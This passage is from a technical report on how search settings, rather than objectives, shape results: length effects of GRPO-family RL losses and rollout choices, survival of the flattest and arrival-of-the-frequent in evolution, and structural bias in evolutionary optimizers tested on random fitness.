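Suppose a response has gone irreparably wrong after 100 tokens, and the model is equally likely to stop there or continue to 1,000 tokens. If the update isn't divided by response length, both choices get the same penalty and their effects cancel on average. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token ten times larger for stopping, so training makes stopping rarer. If the response is already certain to be right, stopping gets the larger reward per token instead, so training makes it more common.

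The effects cancel on average if length and correctness are unrelated and the text so far can't be used to predict whether the answer will be right, because the advantages add up to zero. The division can therefore lengthen failing answers without lengthening all answers only if the model writes something recognizably different when it is failing.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the response's length. They derived it from the expected reward, whose gradient contains neither of GRPO's two divisions.

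They call the length effect a bias of GRPO's objective, but they use "objective" to mean the whole formula above. This report counts that formula as the loss, so the effect is a search artifact. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats policy-gradient methods for language models as optimizing the same expected reward but differing in which responses enter the update and how the reward becomes a weight on each token.

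Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics separately with the GRPO and Dr. GRPO losses, rewarding only correct final answers. Responses got longer as the reward rose under both losses. They kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth. Wrong answers on five test sets were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO.

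This is good evidence that the loss affects length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once. Responses also grew under the corrected loss, so some of the growth must have another cause.

The paper also compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from, on 500 mathematics questions. The lengths are in characters and exclude responses that the length limit cut off.

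| Answers | Before training | After training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If the division by length had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown more than right ones. Both grew by almost the same factor, so these figures don't support the idea that the division was the main cause in R1-Zero. The figures don't rule out a contribution, since the longest wrong answers may be among those cut off and there was no second R1-Zero trained with a different loss.

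Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. The finding weakens the evidence from other projects, which had reported growing responses with PPO and so seemed to show that the growth didn't depend on GRPO.

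### What the reward can explain

Wrong answers can be longer than right ones even if the loss does not cause the difference, because hard problems tend to need more steps and also produce more of the wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues themselves explain the gap between right and wrong answers in the table this way. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports the same pattern in two already trained models. On one set of mathematics problems, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000, and the longest responses were to problems that the models consistently failed.

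A reward for correct answers can also encourage length directly. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) points out that a model may become more certain of its final answer by writing more before giving it. If the reward has no length penalty, the extra tokens don't lower it.

Responses can still grow past the length that improves accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained several models with and without length penalties in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote more than 12,000 tokens per response on the 2024 AIME problems and solved 19.5%. With the best penalty, it wrote about 6,600 and solved 24.7%. The unpenalized run used a loss that doesn't divide by each response's own length, so that division can't explain the extra length. On the harder 2025 problems, accuracy kept rising with length, so the most useful length depends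 on the problems.

### The same lengthening from supervised training

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, found a similar increase in response length with a simpler procedure. The model writes five answers to each problem, and a program checks them. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with equal fixed weights instead of advantages. A second version trains only on the right answers.

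On Countdown, the arithmetic game from the comparison of optimizers, Qwen2.5-1.5B's wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer with both GRPO and the two-sided version. With the version that used only right answers, wrong answers stayed about as long as right ones. The length of right answers changed little under any method.

Training on wrong answers therefore seems to drive the lengthening. Samineni and colleagues attribute the effect to spreading the advantage evenly over the tokens and dividing it by length, but no run kept the wrong answers and dropped the division. The methods also reached different accuracies, with 71% for GRPO, 66% for the two-sided version and 54% for the version trained only on right answers. A more accurate model fails mostly on hard problems, so its remaining wrong answers may be longer for that reason alone.

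Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They used GRPO to train one version of a 7B model on only right answers and another on only wrong answers, then lowered the limit on response length in testing from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell by 3.9 points after training on wrong answers and by 1.3 after training on right ones. The model trained on wrong answers evidently relied more on long responses.

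### How large is the effect?

In some GRPO runs, responses barely lengthen. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 training steps, right answers to grade-school problems still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295, though these averages come from only 100 test problems. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), responses under ordinary GRPO stayed at around 650 tokens throughout training.

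Nohara and colleagues suggest that models differ because their response lengths vary by different amounts. With GRPO's averaging, wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base became much longer than right ones, and training was unstable. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long solutions, trained stably. Early in training, the standard deviation of response lengths for a single problem was 110% of the mean for the Qwen3 model and 45% for the R1 model. Dividing by response length matters more when lengths vary more, since equally long responses would all get the same weight per token.

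Dividing by response length can also favor shorter outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, short lists were more likely to earn above-average rewards, and dividing by length gave their tokens extra weight. The paper argues that this pushed the model toward listing fewer objects, and it uses Dr. GRPO's constant divisor to prevent this.

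### Averaging over tokens instead of responses

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

1/(L_1 + … + L_G) × Σ_i Σ_t min( ρ(i,t) A_i, clip(ρ(i,t)) A_i )

Every token in the group then has the same weight, so a long wrong answer is penalized as much per token as a short one, but long responses have more total influence. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total weights of right and wrong answers are proportional to their average lengths. If wrong answers average 2,000 tokens and right ones 1,000, the wrong answers have twice the total weight.

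Huang and colleagues call this a bias too, but it differs from the one in GRPO. For a single problem, the gradient of the expected reward has the same imbalance, because a longer response contains more tokens whose probabilities can change. Token averaging therefore matches this gradient more closely within a group, although the imbalance may make training less stable.

The balanced rule averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by its number of responses. In tests of the three rules on two models and two training sets, with everything else the same, neither of the older rules was consistently better. The balanced rule finished training with the highest average accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but the gap between the best and worst rules was never more than 3.4 points. The choice of average seems to affect accuracy less than it affects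 which responses contribute most to the update.

### Why GSPO can shorten responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a method from Alibaba, clips whole responses instead of single tokens. It uses one ratio for the entire response:

s_i = (current probability of response i / its probability when written)^(1/L_i)

The ratio s_i is the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. When it moves too far in the direction that the advantage favors, the whole response drops out of the update. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this method clips about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO clips, yet trains more efficiently.

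Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a 7B vision-language model once with GRPO and once with GSPO, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO. The model, data and reward were the same, so the difference in direction is an artifact of the search procedure.

They explain it by an imbalance between right and wrong answers. In GRPO, the updates from the two roughly cancel, so they consider the effect of dividing by length "not very significant". They also say that low accuracy tips GRPO toward longer responses, but the advantages add up to zero at any accuracy. GSPO also divides by length, but its clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones. This is because training raises the ratio of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, and the limits in their runs let the ratio rise by 0.0025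 but fall by only 0.002. Right answers then dominate the update, and among them the division favors short ones. This explanation is plausible, but a run with equal limits would have tested it more directly.

Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division. Average lengths in tokens on validation problems were:

| Model | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 |
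| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 |

LUSPO was also more accurate, scoring 14.7% against 11.8% on the 2024 AIME problems for the smaller model and 83.6% against 76.7% for the larger. The reward penalized very long responses, but only those within 4,096 tokens of the 32,768-token limit, so the penalty probably had little effect on these averages.

The training problems also affected response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems, responses grew under GSPO instead of shrinking, and grew longer still under LUSPO. Changing the problems changes which responses earn rewards, so the effect of the reward can outweigh GSPO's tendency to shorten responses.

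Length also enters GSPO through the ratio. If every token becomes 0.1% more probable, a 100-token response becomes about 1.1 times as probable as before, and a 1,000-token response about 2.7 times. GSPO assigns both a ratio of 1.001, a mismatch that *ReSPO* (2026) criticizes.

Averaging over more tokens also makes the ratio vary less. If the changes in different tokens were independent, making a response four times as long would halve the spread of its average. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) confirms that GSPO clips long responses less often than short ones. RLOO, a related method, does the opposite when it uses the full ratio without the exponent 1/L. GSPO's clipping therefore removes short correct answers more often than long ones, which should weaken the tendency toward shorter responses. The net effect is hard to predict from the formula, so the measured shortening is better evidence.

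### Rollout settings

The procedure includes how responses are sampled as well as the loss. Experimenters can change the sampling while keeping the reward fixed.

A low sampling temperature makes the responses in a group more alike, so more groups earn identical rewards and give the model nothing to learn from. Too high a temperature can have the same result by making every response wrong. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared training at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 and tested both models at 0.6, so that only the training differed. The model trained at 0.6 learned more slowly.

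The evidence on temperature and length is more limited. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, the model learned to adjust its own sampling temperature as it wrote, and its responses became 30% to 40% longer than under GRPO with a fixed temperature. The paper attributes the increase to higher temperatures at important decisions, which led the model to explore more steps. But learning when to change the temperature alters more than choosing a different fixed temperature would, so the result doesn't show how temperature alone affects length.

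A larger group of responses to a problem is more likely to include both right and wrong answers. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two common training sets, and only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other had both. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses will be mixed 34% of the time and a group of 32 will be mixed 81% of the time. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) finds that this is the main reason GRPO improves with group size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and found that models learned most from the same number of problems with groups of 32, while the best group size for a fixed compute budget depended on how large the budget was.

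Those comparisons concern accuracy and efficiency, not length. Group size could still affect length indirectly. Larger groups let the model learn from more of the very hard problems, where long answers may help, but also from more of the very easy ones, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

A team can also sample a large group of responses and train on only some of them. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) trains on the shortest. On hard problems, its model's responses averaged about 18,200 tokens after ordinary GRPO, 16,300 after training on the shortest eight of 16, and 14,900 after training on the shortest eight of 24. The reward stayed the same, but the selection rule was designed to favor short responses.

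Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce the reduction in length. When they kept only the shortest eight of 16 responses, two models produced longer responses than they did without the selection. They suggest that discarding long responses also discards long wrong answers that could have taught the model to avoid rambling. Their baseline used DAPO's averaging, which punishes every token of a wrong answer equally, so discarding these answers removed more of this training signal than it would have under GRPO.

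They also found that reusing responses for several updates can reduce response length. With DAPO's default setting, which makes 16 updates from each batch of responses, Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote shorter and less accurate answers as training went on. With one update per batch, its responses got longer and its accuracy held steady. Both runs used the same reward, though their batch sizes also differed.

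Mu and colleagues compared a limit on rollout length with a change to the reward. They continued training a 1.5B model whose responses averaged 6,057 tokens. Capping rollouts at 8,192 tokens shortened its responses by 5.6%, and a cap of 4,096 shortened them by 7.6%. Combining the 8,192-token cap with a reward for brevity on easy problems shortened them by 25.8%, with little loss of accuracy. The cap also works partly through the reward, because a response that is cut off before its answer gets no reward.

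## Mutation rate and the supply of variation in evolution

As described in the comparison of optimizers, evolution strategies may favor networks that withstand random changes to their weights. Biologists study a similar effect in natural evolution, which is also a search whose settings can change while the measure of fitness stays the same. These settings include the mutation rate, the population size and the forms that mutations tend to produce.

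### Slower replicators that win

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, make occasional copying errors and compete for processor time. In 2001, Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and colleagues used them to test how the mutation rate affects which organisms survive. Each of 40 ancestors founded two populations in identical environments, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reports that after 1,000 generations, organisms from the low-mutation populations generally copied themselves faster. They were at least 50% faster in 12 of the 40 pairs, and more than ten times faster in two of those.

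The researchers then made the two strains in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster strain always won at low rates, and the slower strain always drove it to extinction at high rates. According to Caltech, where Wilke and Adami worked, the mutation rate was the only part of the environment that varied.

A strain's growth depends on how fast it copies itself and how many of the copies survive their mutations. Suppose strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B, but only one in ten of A's mutations is harmless, compared with one in five of B's, and all other mutations are lethal.

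| Offspring with a mutation | Growth of A | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.83 | 0.60 |
| All | 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.20 |

B overtakes A once about 91% of offspring carry a mutation, although neither strain's copying speed has changed.

Most real mutations fall between harmless and lethal. Wilke and Adami therefore picture fitness as a landscape, with strain A on a high, narrow peak and strain B on a lower, broader one. Frequent mutations push most of A's descendants down the steep slopes, while B's descendants lose little height. When this lets B outcompete A, biologists call it survival of the flattest.

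The mutation rate also affects how the evolved programs work. At high rates, digital organisms became more robust even when their length was fixed, typically by copying themselves more slowly. They seem to have done this by storing information redundantly and losing highly optimized functions.

Survival of the flattest can be much stronger for designs with many traits. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) analyzes it for peaks and mutations that both follow a bell curve. Suppose one peak is five times as wide as another, and every offspring differs from its parent in each trait by about a tenth of the narrow peak's width. With one trait, the narrow peak has to be only 4% higher to win. With ten traits it has to be 49% higher, and with 100 traits about 54 times as high, because the losses from each trait multiply.

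### The re-examination and the virus experiment

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*. The software gives each organism a random initial priority so that they don't all copy themselves at once. The original team had drawn these priorities once for each pair and reused them in every competition, while Comas and colleagues drew new ones for every run. Slower strains still won at high mutation rates, but the average mutation rate at which they began to win rose from 1.39 to 2.05 mutations per copied genome. The results varied a lot between pairs. In one, this threshold fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another showed no clear pattern.

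The main finding therefore held up, but the exact threshold depends partly on chance at the start. Comas and colleagues doubted that the effect occurs in natural RNA viruses, which usually have about one mutation or fewer per copied genome.

Two years later, Sanjuán, Cuevas, Moya and colleagues (2007) found the effect in a virus after raising its mutation rate with chemicals. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. Population A outcompeted population B under ordinary conditions, but A's advantage shrank as the team added more of a mutation-causing drug, and above about 30 micrograms per milliliter B won. A second drug also shifted the competition toward B.

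The team measured robustness separately by growing 24 lines from each population, repeatedly restarting each from a tiny sample so that harmful mutations could build up by chance. They estimated that the average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in A as in B. Sequencing also showed that B carried more mutations than A during treatment, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that B kept the drug out of its genome.

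This experiment shows that a robust population can win when mutations are frequent. The two populations already had different histories, so the experiment doesn't show that frequent mutations made B robust. The evidence that frequent mutations produce robustness comes from the digital organisms.

### Is robustness simply part of fitness?

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, treat the effect as ordinary natural selection acting on effective fitness, which is replication rate multiplied by robustness. In their account, the strain with the highest effective fitness wins at every mutation rate, so selection favors only effective fitness.

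Effective fitness depends on the mutation rate, so it changes with the setting under test, like the redescribed objectives for greedy decoding and best-of-N. Replication rate without mutations stays the same, so if that is the objective, a higher mutation rate changes the winner without changing the objective, and the winner's robustness is a search artifact.

However, nobody gave the viruses or the digital organisms an objective, and effective fitness better predicts which of them will survive. The distinction matters more when someone has written a fitness function. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* (Aston, Channon and colleagues, 2013) used one that gave 15 points to the top of a narrow peak and 10 to the top of a broad one, whatever the mutation rate. Above a critical rate, populations lost the narrow peak but could still hold the broad one. An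 engineer who wanted the 15-point design would have received a worse one, even under a new definition of fitness.

The critical rate was much lower in small populations, especially those of 100 or fewer, so population size also affects which design survives. Comas and colleagues had found no general effect of population size, but their smallest populations had 250 organisms.

### Common forms arrive first

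Selection can act only on forms that have already appeared. Many genotypes (sets of genetic instructions) can produce the same phenotype (the resulting form), and some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others. In RNA, the genotype is a string written in four chemical letters, and the phenotype is the shape it folds into. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that for strings of 20 letters, the most common shape has about ten billion times as many genotypes as the rarest. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* also finds unequal phenotype frequencies in two models of proteins.

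Schaper and Louis (2014) found in *The Arrival of the Frequent* that a population discovers a phenotype roughly ten times faster if ten times as many genotypes produce it. In one simulation, a population of short RNA strings could evolve into either of two fitter shapes. The shape produced by more genotypes was much more likely to take over, even when the other was much fitter.

To see why, suppose a population of 1,000 produces ten mutants per generation. Even a fitter mutant often dies out by chance before spreading, so the table includes a standard estimate of the probability that it takes over the population.

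| | Common form | Rare form |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutants | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fitness advantage | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that a single mutant takes over | 9% | 31% |
| Average wait for a mutant that takes over | 1,100 generations | 32,000 generations |

The common form comes first about 97% of the time. If the two forms were equally frequent, the fitter one would come first 77% of the time. Higher fitness can't make up for the difference in supply, because even if every mutant of the rare form took over, that form would come first in only about 10% of runs. Once the common form has taken over, the population may be stuck with it. In Schaper and Louis's simulation, no single mutation led from one of the two fitter shapes to the other.

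In this "arrival of the frequent", the fitter form loses because it hasn't appeared, whereas in survival of the flattest it is present and still loses. Raising the mutation rate makes a rare form more likely to appear but also harder to keep, because rare forms are usually less robust.

By the definitions used here, the unequal supply of forms is closest to a model effect. It determines which forms random mutation produces before selection, much as a language model's probabilities determine which texts it samples. The search settings affect how much of this bias remains in the outcome, since a longer run or a higher mutation rate gives rare forms more chances to appear.

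### Why simple forms are common

Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, use the example of a monkey at a keyboard to explain which forms are likely to be common. The monkey has to hit 1,000 correct keys in a row to type "01" 500 times, but only 21 to type a program that prints the same text. Random programs therefore produce simple, repetitive outputs far more often than random typing does. Genes are like programs in that they direct growth instead of listing the parts of the finished form.

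For a broad class of such mappings, the probability that a random input produces output x is at most

2^(−a K(x) + b)

where K(x) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants for the mapping. Complex outputs must therefore be rare. Simple outputs can be common but don't have to be, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

Martin and colleagues tested this on biomorphs, the branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker* to illustrate the power of natural selection. Eight whole-number genes set each figure's lines, and a ninth sets its number of growth stages. They generated the figures for all 46 million genotypes within a chosen range and found about 10 million distinct forms. About 9 million of these came from only two genotypes each, while some simple forms came from 100,000 or more.

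Much of the difference comes from unused genes. With one growth stage, the drawing uses only one of the eight line genes, so the other seven can take any of 7⁷ = 823,543 combinations without changing the figure. But simple forms were still more common when the researchers fixed the number of stages at its maximum, so unused genes explain only part of the difference.

In simulated evolution with two fitter forms available, the more frequent one took over first across a range of fitness values, even though the other was fitter. This bias may not have affected Dawkins's own examples much, because most of the figures in his book are complex and Martin and colleagues estimate that they have similarly few genotypes.

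Johnston and colleagues applied the same idea to real biological structures in 2022. They represented protein complexes, or groups of joined proteins, as square tiles with sticky edges. Symmetric complexes are simple in this model because they reuse the same tiles and rules. As *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis, 2026) summarizes the result, random rules produced highly symmetric shapes exponentially more often than asymmetric ones, and the mix of symmetries closely matched that of the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. Johnston and colleagues also found a bias toward simplicity in RNA shapes and in a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast.

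### Does symmetry work better?

The adaptationist alternative is that selection favors symmetric structures because they work better. Agrawal and colleagues note that designs with few kinds of parts take fewer resources to make and may assemble reliably under a wider range of conditions. They leave open whether such designs are common in nature because of these advantages or because evolution produces them more easily.

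The match with the Protein Data Bank supports the second explanation, because the model contained no information about what the complexes do. But the match isn't decisive, since selection for symmetry would also make symmetric complexes common.

Martin and colleagues cite more specific evidence from RNA, a comparison of simplified shapes for strings of 126 letters. About 10¹² such shapes are possible. A database of functional RNA contained 68 of them, all among the 96 with the most genotypes. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* also reports that random sampling of genotypes, which ignores selection, predicts how often shapes occur in nature. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the most useful shapes also had the most genotypes, unless their advantage were robustness, which tends to increase with the number of genotypes. Selection still matters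 for the sequence, because a random string is unlikely to perform a particular function.

Experiments could further separate the two explanations. If researchers built asymmetric versions of a natural complex and these worked as well as the original, better function could not explain why asymmetric forms are rare. Researchers could also compare new mutants with established forms, which should be more symmetric than the mutants if selection favors symmetry.

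Another test would be to compare equally symmetric structures. In the three-dimensional model that Agrawal and colleagues studied, a rod of four cubes and a square of four cubes have the same symmetry, but the rod takes more information to assemble. If ease of discovery matters, structures like the square should be more common in nature than structures like the rod, a difference that symmetry alone gives no reason to expect.

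Finding that common forms are fitter than average would not settle the question, because this could happen even if fitness were random. In their review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) consider forms that receive random fitness values between 0 and 1. A form is a peak if it is fitter than every form that one mutation can reach from it. The average fitness of a peak is 4/5 if it has three such neighbors and 31/32 if it has 30. Common forms tend to have more neighbors, so common forms that are peaks would tend to be fitter than rarer peaks.

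According to the review, many mappings from genotype to phenotype share an unequal supply of variation and a bias toward simplicity. The review also cites a 2025 model of leaf development by Malone and colleagues, in which a bias toward simpler leaves could explain evolutionary trends without selection.

It is less clear how much these biases constrain evolution. A large set of equivalent genotypes can give a population more routes to other forms, but the population may not take them. On average, 68% of simulated walks through a biomorph landscape ended on a local peak, and the other 32% had not finished after a million steps. Most of the models in the review assume strong selection and rare mutations, so they leave out the conditions for survival of the flattest.

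## Evolutionary algorithms run on random fitness

In nature, it is hard to tell whether a form is common because selection favored it or because mutation often produces it. Researchers can separate these two causes in optimization algorithms by making fitness random, so that selection carries no information.

### Where the winners lie

Kononova, Corne and colleagues proposed a test for optimizers in *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014). The optimizer searches for the best point in a space where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Each time it evaluates a point, it receives an independent random number between 0 and 1 as the fitness. The researchers run the optimizer many times and record the best point from each run.

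When fitness is random, no region is better than any other, so the winners of many runs should spread evenly over the space. If an optimizer draws N points uniformly at random, each point is equally likely to get the best score wherever it lies, so the winner has the same distribution as any other point. An optimizer can converge on one spot in each run and still be unbiased, as long as those spots are spread evenly across runs. If they cluster at the centre or the edges, the optimizer has structural bias.

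Kononova and colleagues tested two common algorithms on points with 30 coordinates, running each setting 50 times for 300,000 evaluations per run. Their genetic algorithm picks two parents, blends their coordinates into a child, and adds a little noise. The child replaces the worst member of the population if it scores at least as well. In particle swarm optimization, each candidate keeps moving, with a pull toward the best point it has found so far and the best point any candidate has found.

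| Population | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Barely noticeable clustering at the centre | Winners near the corners, few in the middle |
| 20 | Mild clustering at the centre | Close to even |
| 100 | Strong clustering at the centre | Winners nearer one corner than the opposite one |

A larger population made the genetic algorithm more biased here, although people often enlarge a population to make a search explore more widely. The random number generator was probably not responsible, since its sequences looked no different from sequences based on atmospheric noise.

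### Why blending leads to the centre

The genetic algorithm computes each coordinate of a child as

first parent + α × (second parent − first parent)

where α is a random number between −d and 1 + d, and d is 0.25. The child usually lies between its parents and sometimes slightly beyond them. For randomly chosen parents, its average squared distance from the population's mean, before the noise, is 2(1 + d + d²)/3 times that of a current member. With d = 0.25 this factor is 0.875, so blending gradually shrinks the population toward its own mean. In a large population, d would have to exceed about 0.37 to prevent this.

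Kononova and colleagues prove that a widely spread population contracts on average if d is below a certain limit. They also argue that this limit becomes easier to meet as the population grows, which would explain the stronger bias. But under their formula the limit falls from 0.72 for a population of 5 to 0.38 for one of 100, so it becomes harder to meet.

The starting points offer a better explanation. The mean of 100 random points is almost always close to the centre, but the mean of five can be far from it. The mean of five also drifts faster, because each new child makes up a fifth of the population. If the population blends until all its members coincide, with no noise or edge effects, the variance of the final points across many runs is 80% of a uniform distribution's variance for a population of 5, 46% for 20 and 14% for 100. Real runs don't converge this far. On random fitness, the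 child from evaluation number t enters a population of N with probability N/t, so only about 800 of the 300,000 children would ever enter a population of 100.

### Two pulls on a real problem

Kononova and colleagues describe the population on a real problem as pulled toward better fitness by the landscape and toward certain regions of the search space by the algorithm's own bias. Random fitness removes the landscape's pull, which makes the algorithm's bias visible.

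They then ran the genetic algorithm on standard test functions. On one, whose optimum lies at the edge of the range, all three population sizes reached similar fitness, but the larger populations failed to find good solutions near the edge. On another, fitness was again similar, but the winners were spread across the whole range when the population was 5 and avoided its outer parts when it was 100. Two other functions showed no such difference, and functions with a single peak were generally less sensitive to population size.

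This pattern fits the idea that a strong pull from the fitness landscape overcomes the algorithm's bias. However, population size also affects how thoroughly a genetic algorithm searches, so bias may not be the only cause of the differences.

### What happens at the edges

Population size does not affect bias in every algorithm. Differential evolution creates new candidates by adding the difference between two members of the population to another member. Caraffini, Kononova and Corne (2019) tested eight versions in *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* and found no clear link between bias and population size. Only one version was clearly biased, and its bias depended partly on how it treated points outside the allowed range.

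When a point falls outside the allowed range, an optimizer can give it a very bad score, wrap it around to the opposite side, or move it to the nearest edge. This choice can affect much of the search, though designers often treat it as a detail. If each coordinate independently leaves the range 2% of the time, 45% of points with 30 coordinates and 87% of points with 100 coordinates need correcting. Moving out-of-range points to the nearest edge leaves many exactly on the boundary, where an even spread would have practically none.

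Some algorithms avoid structural bias by design. *Is there Anisotropy in Structural Bias?* (2021) names evolution strategies as an exception, because their designers aim for a search that doesn't drift in any direction under random selection. When evolution strategies trained language models, the weights moved a long way at random, but this isn't structural bias because the random walk had no preferred direction.

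### Thirty-nine tests for evenness

Early researchers judged the spread of winners by eye or with a single statistical test, and often missed mild biases. Vermetten, van Stein and colleagues (2021) automated this analysis in *BIAS*, an open-source toolbox with 39 tests, 36 that examine one coordinate at a time and three that examine all coordinates together.

One test isn't enough because winners can be unevenly distributed in many ways. They may gather at the centre, at the edges or in scattered clusters, leave gaps, or take only certain regularly spaced values. The Anderson–Darling test, a standard check of whether a sample follows a given distribution, detects lopsided clusters well. It detects clusters at the exact centre much better if the researcher first converts each value into its distance from the nearest edge.

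With 36 tests on each of 30 coordinates, an unbiased optimizer would fail about 11 tests at the 1% level by chance, so the toolbox corrects for the number of tests. If it still finds bias, a classifier trained on artificial examples identifies the likely type. Fifty runs are usually enough to detect strong bias, but milder forms can require 600.

Vermetten and colleagues applied the toolbox to 432 existing algorithms. The most common biases were toward the centre and toward regularly spaced values, which they call discretization. Van Stein, Caraffini and colleagues (2023) replaced the tests with a neural network in *Deep-BIAS* and found the same two types most prominent among 336 algorithms. These counts don't show how common bias is in general, because 195 of the 336 were versions of differential evolution.

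The two methods sometimes disagreed about differential evolution. When only the statistical tests detected bias, it was usually classified as discretization, and the algorithms involved all moved points that fell outside the search space to the nearest edge. Several winning points therefore had exactly the same coordinate, which the tests easily detect. In these cases, the label reflects how the algorithms handle the edges rather than a preference for regularly spaced values throughout the space.

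### Why centre bias flatters an algorithm

Many simple test functions have their optimum at the origin, in the middle of the allowed range. One of them sums the squares of the coordinates, so it is lowest when every coordinate is zero. Suppose an optimizer ignores fitness and halves every coordinate at each step. Starting anywhere between −5 and 5, it gets within 0.00001 of the optimum in every coordinate after 20 steps. If the optimum moves to 3, the optimizer still approaches 0.

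A real optimizer with a centre bias gets a smaller advantage of the same kind. If a benchmark always puts the optimum at the centre, its scores can't be used to tell this advantage from skill. Benchmark designers can move the optimum away from the centre, and researchers can detect the bias directly by running the optimizer on random fitness.

Vermetten and colleagues argue that a good general-purpose optimizer should find optima equally easily anywhere in the range. A centre bias could still help if engineers set each range around their best guess, since good solutions would then tend to lie near the middle. But even then, it would be better for the engineers to build in that preference deliberately than to rely on an unknown bias.

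### Random fitness with two objectives

With two objectives, such as cost and weight, usually no single design is best on both. The optimizer therefore returns the non-dominated designs, those for which no other design is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Kudela, Bäck and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to this case in *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation*.

Kudela and colleagues used 11 problems in which fitness is unrelated to a design's location. In one, the two objectives are independent random numbers, so there is no real conflict between them and only about ten of 10,000 designs are non-dominated. In another, the second objective is the negative of the first, so every design is non-dominated. The other nine combine three trade-off shapes with three noise levels, which leave about 100, 300 or 1,000 of 10,000 designs non-dominated.

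They ran 120 algorithms from PlatEMO, a software collection, 100 times on each problem with two and with ten coordinates. They used four measures:

- the share of the BIAS toolbox's tests that rejected an even spread;
- a chi-squared test, which compares the number of points in equal sections of the range with the number expected;
- the size of the sections at the edges and the centre, where 1 means as many points as in an even spread;
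- the Clark–Evans index, based on distances between neighboring points, where 1 means a random scatter and lower values mean clustering.

The first three measures look for preferred regions across runs, whereas the Clark–Evans index measures clustering within a run. Three algorithms show how different the results can be:

| Algorithm | Size of edge sections | Clark–Evans index |
|---|---|---|
| NNIA | about 1 | about 0.2 |
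| MOEAPC | about 3 | about 0.9 |
| MMOPSO | about 2.5 | low, but varies by problem |

NNIA's points cluster tightly within each run, but in a different place each time, so it is close to unbiased. MOEAPC spreads its points well within a run but puts too many at the edges. MOEADDU, whose designers aimed to balance convergence and diversity, is the least biased of the algorithms that also keep their points well spread.

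Many of the 120 algorithms were close to unbiased. Others favored the edges, the centre or both. Edge bias was more varied and more severe than centre bias. Kudela and colleagues suspect that much of the edge bias comes from PlatEMO, the software that runs the algorithms, which moves out-of-bounds points to the nearest edge by default. The shape of the trade-off made little difference to bias, but a higher share of non-dominated designs increased both edge bias and clustering.

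### Programs that keep growing

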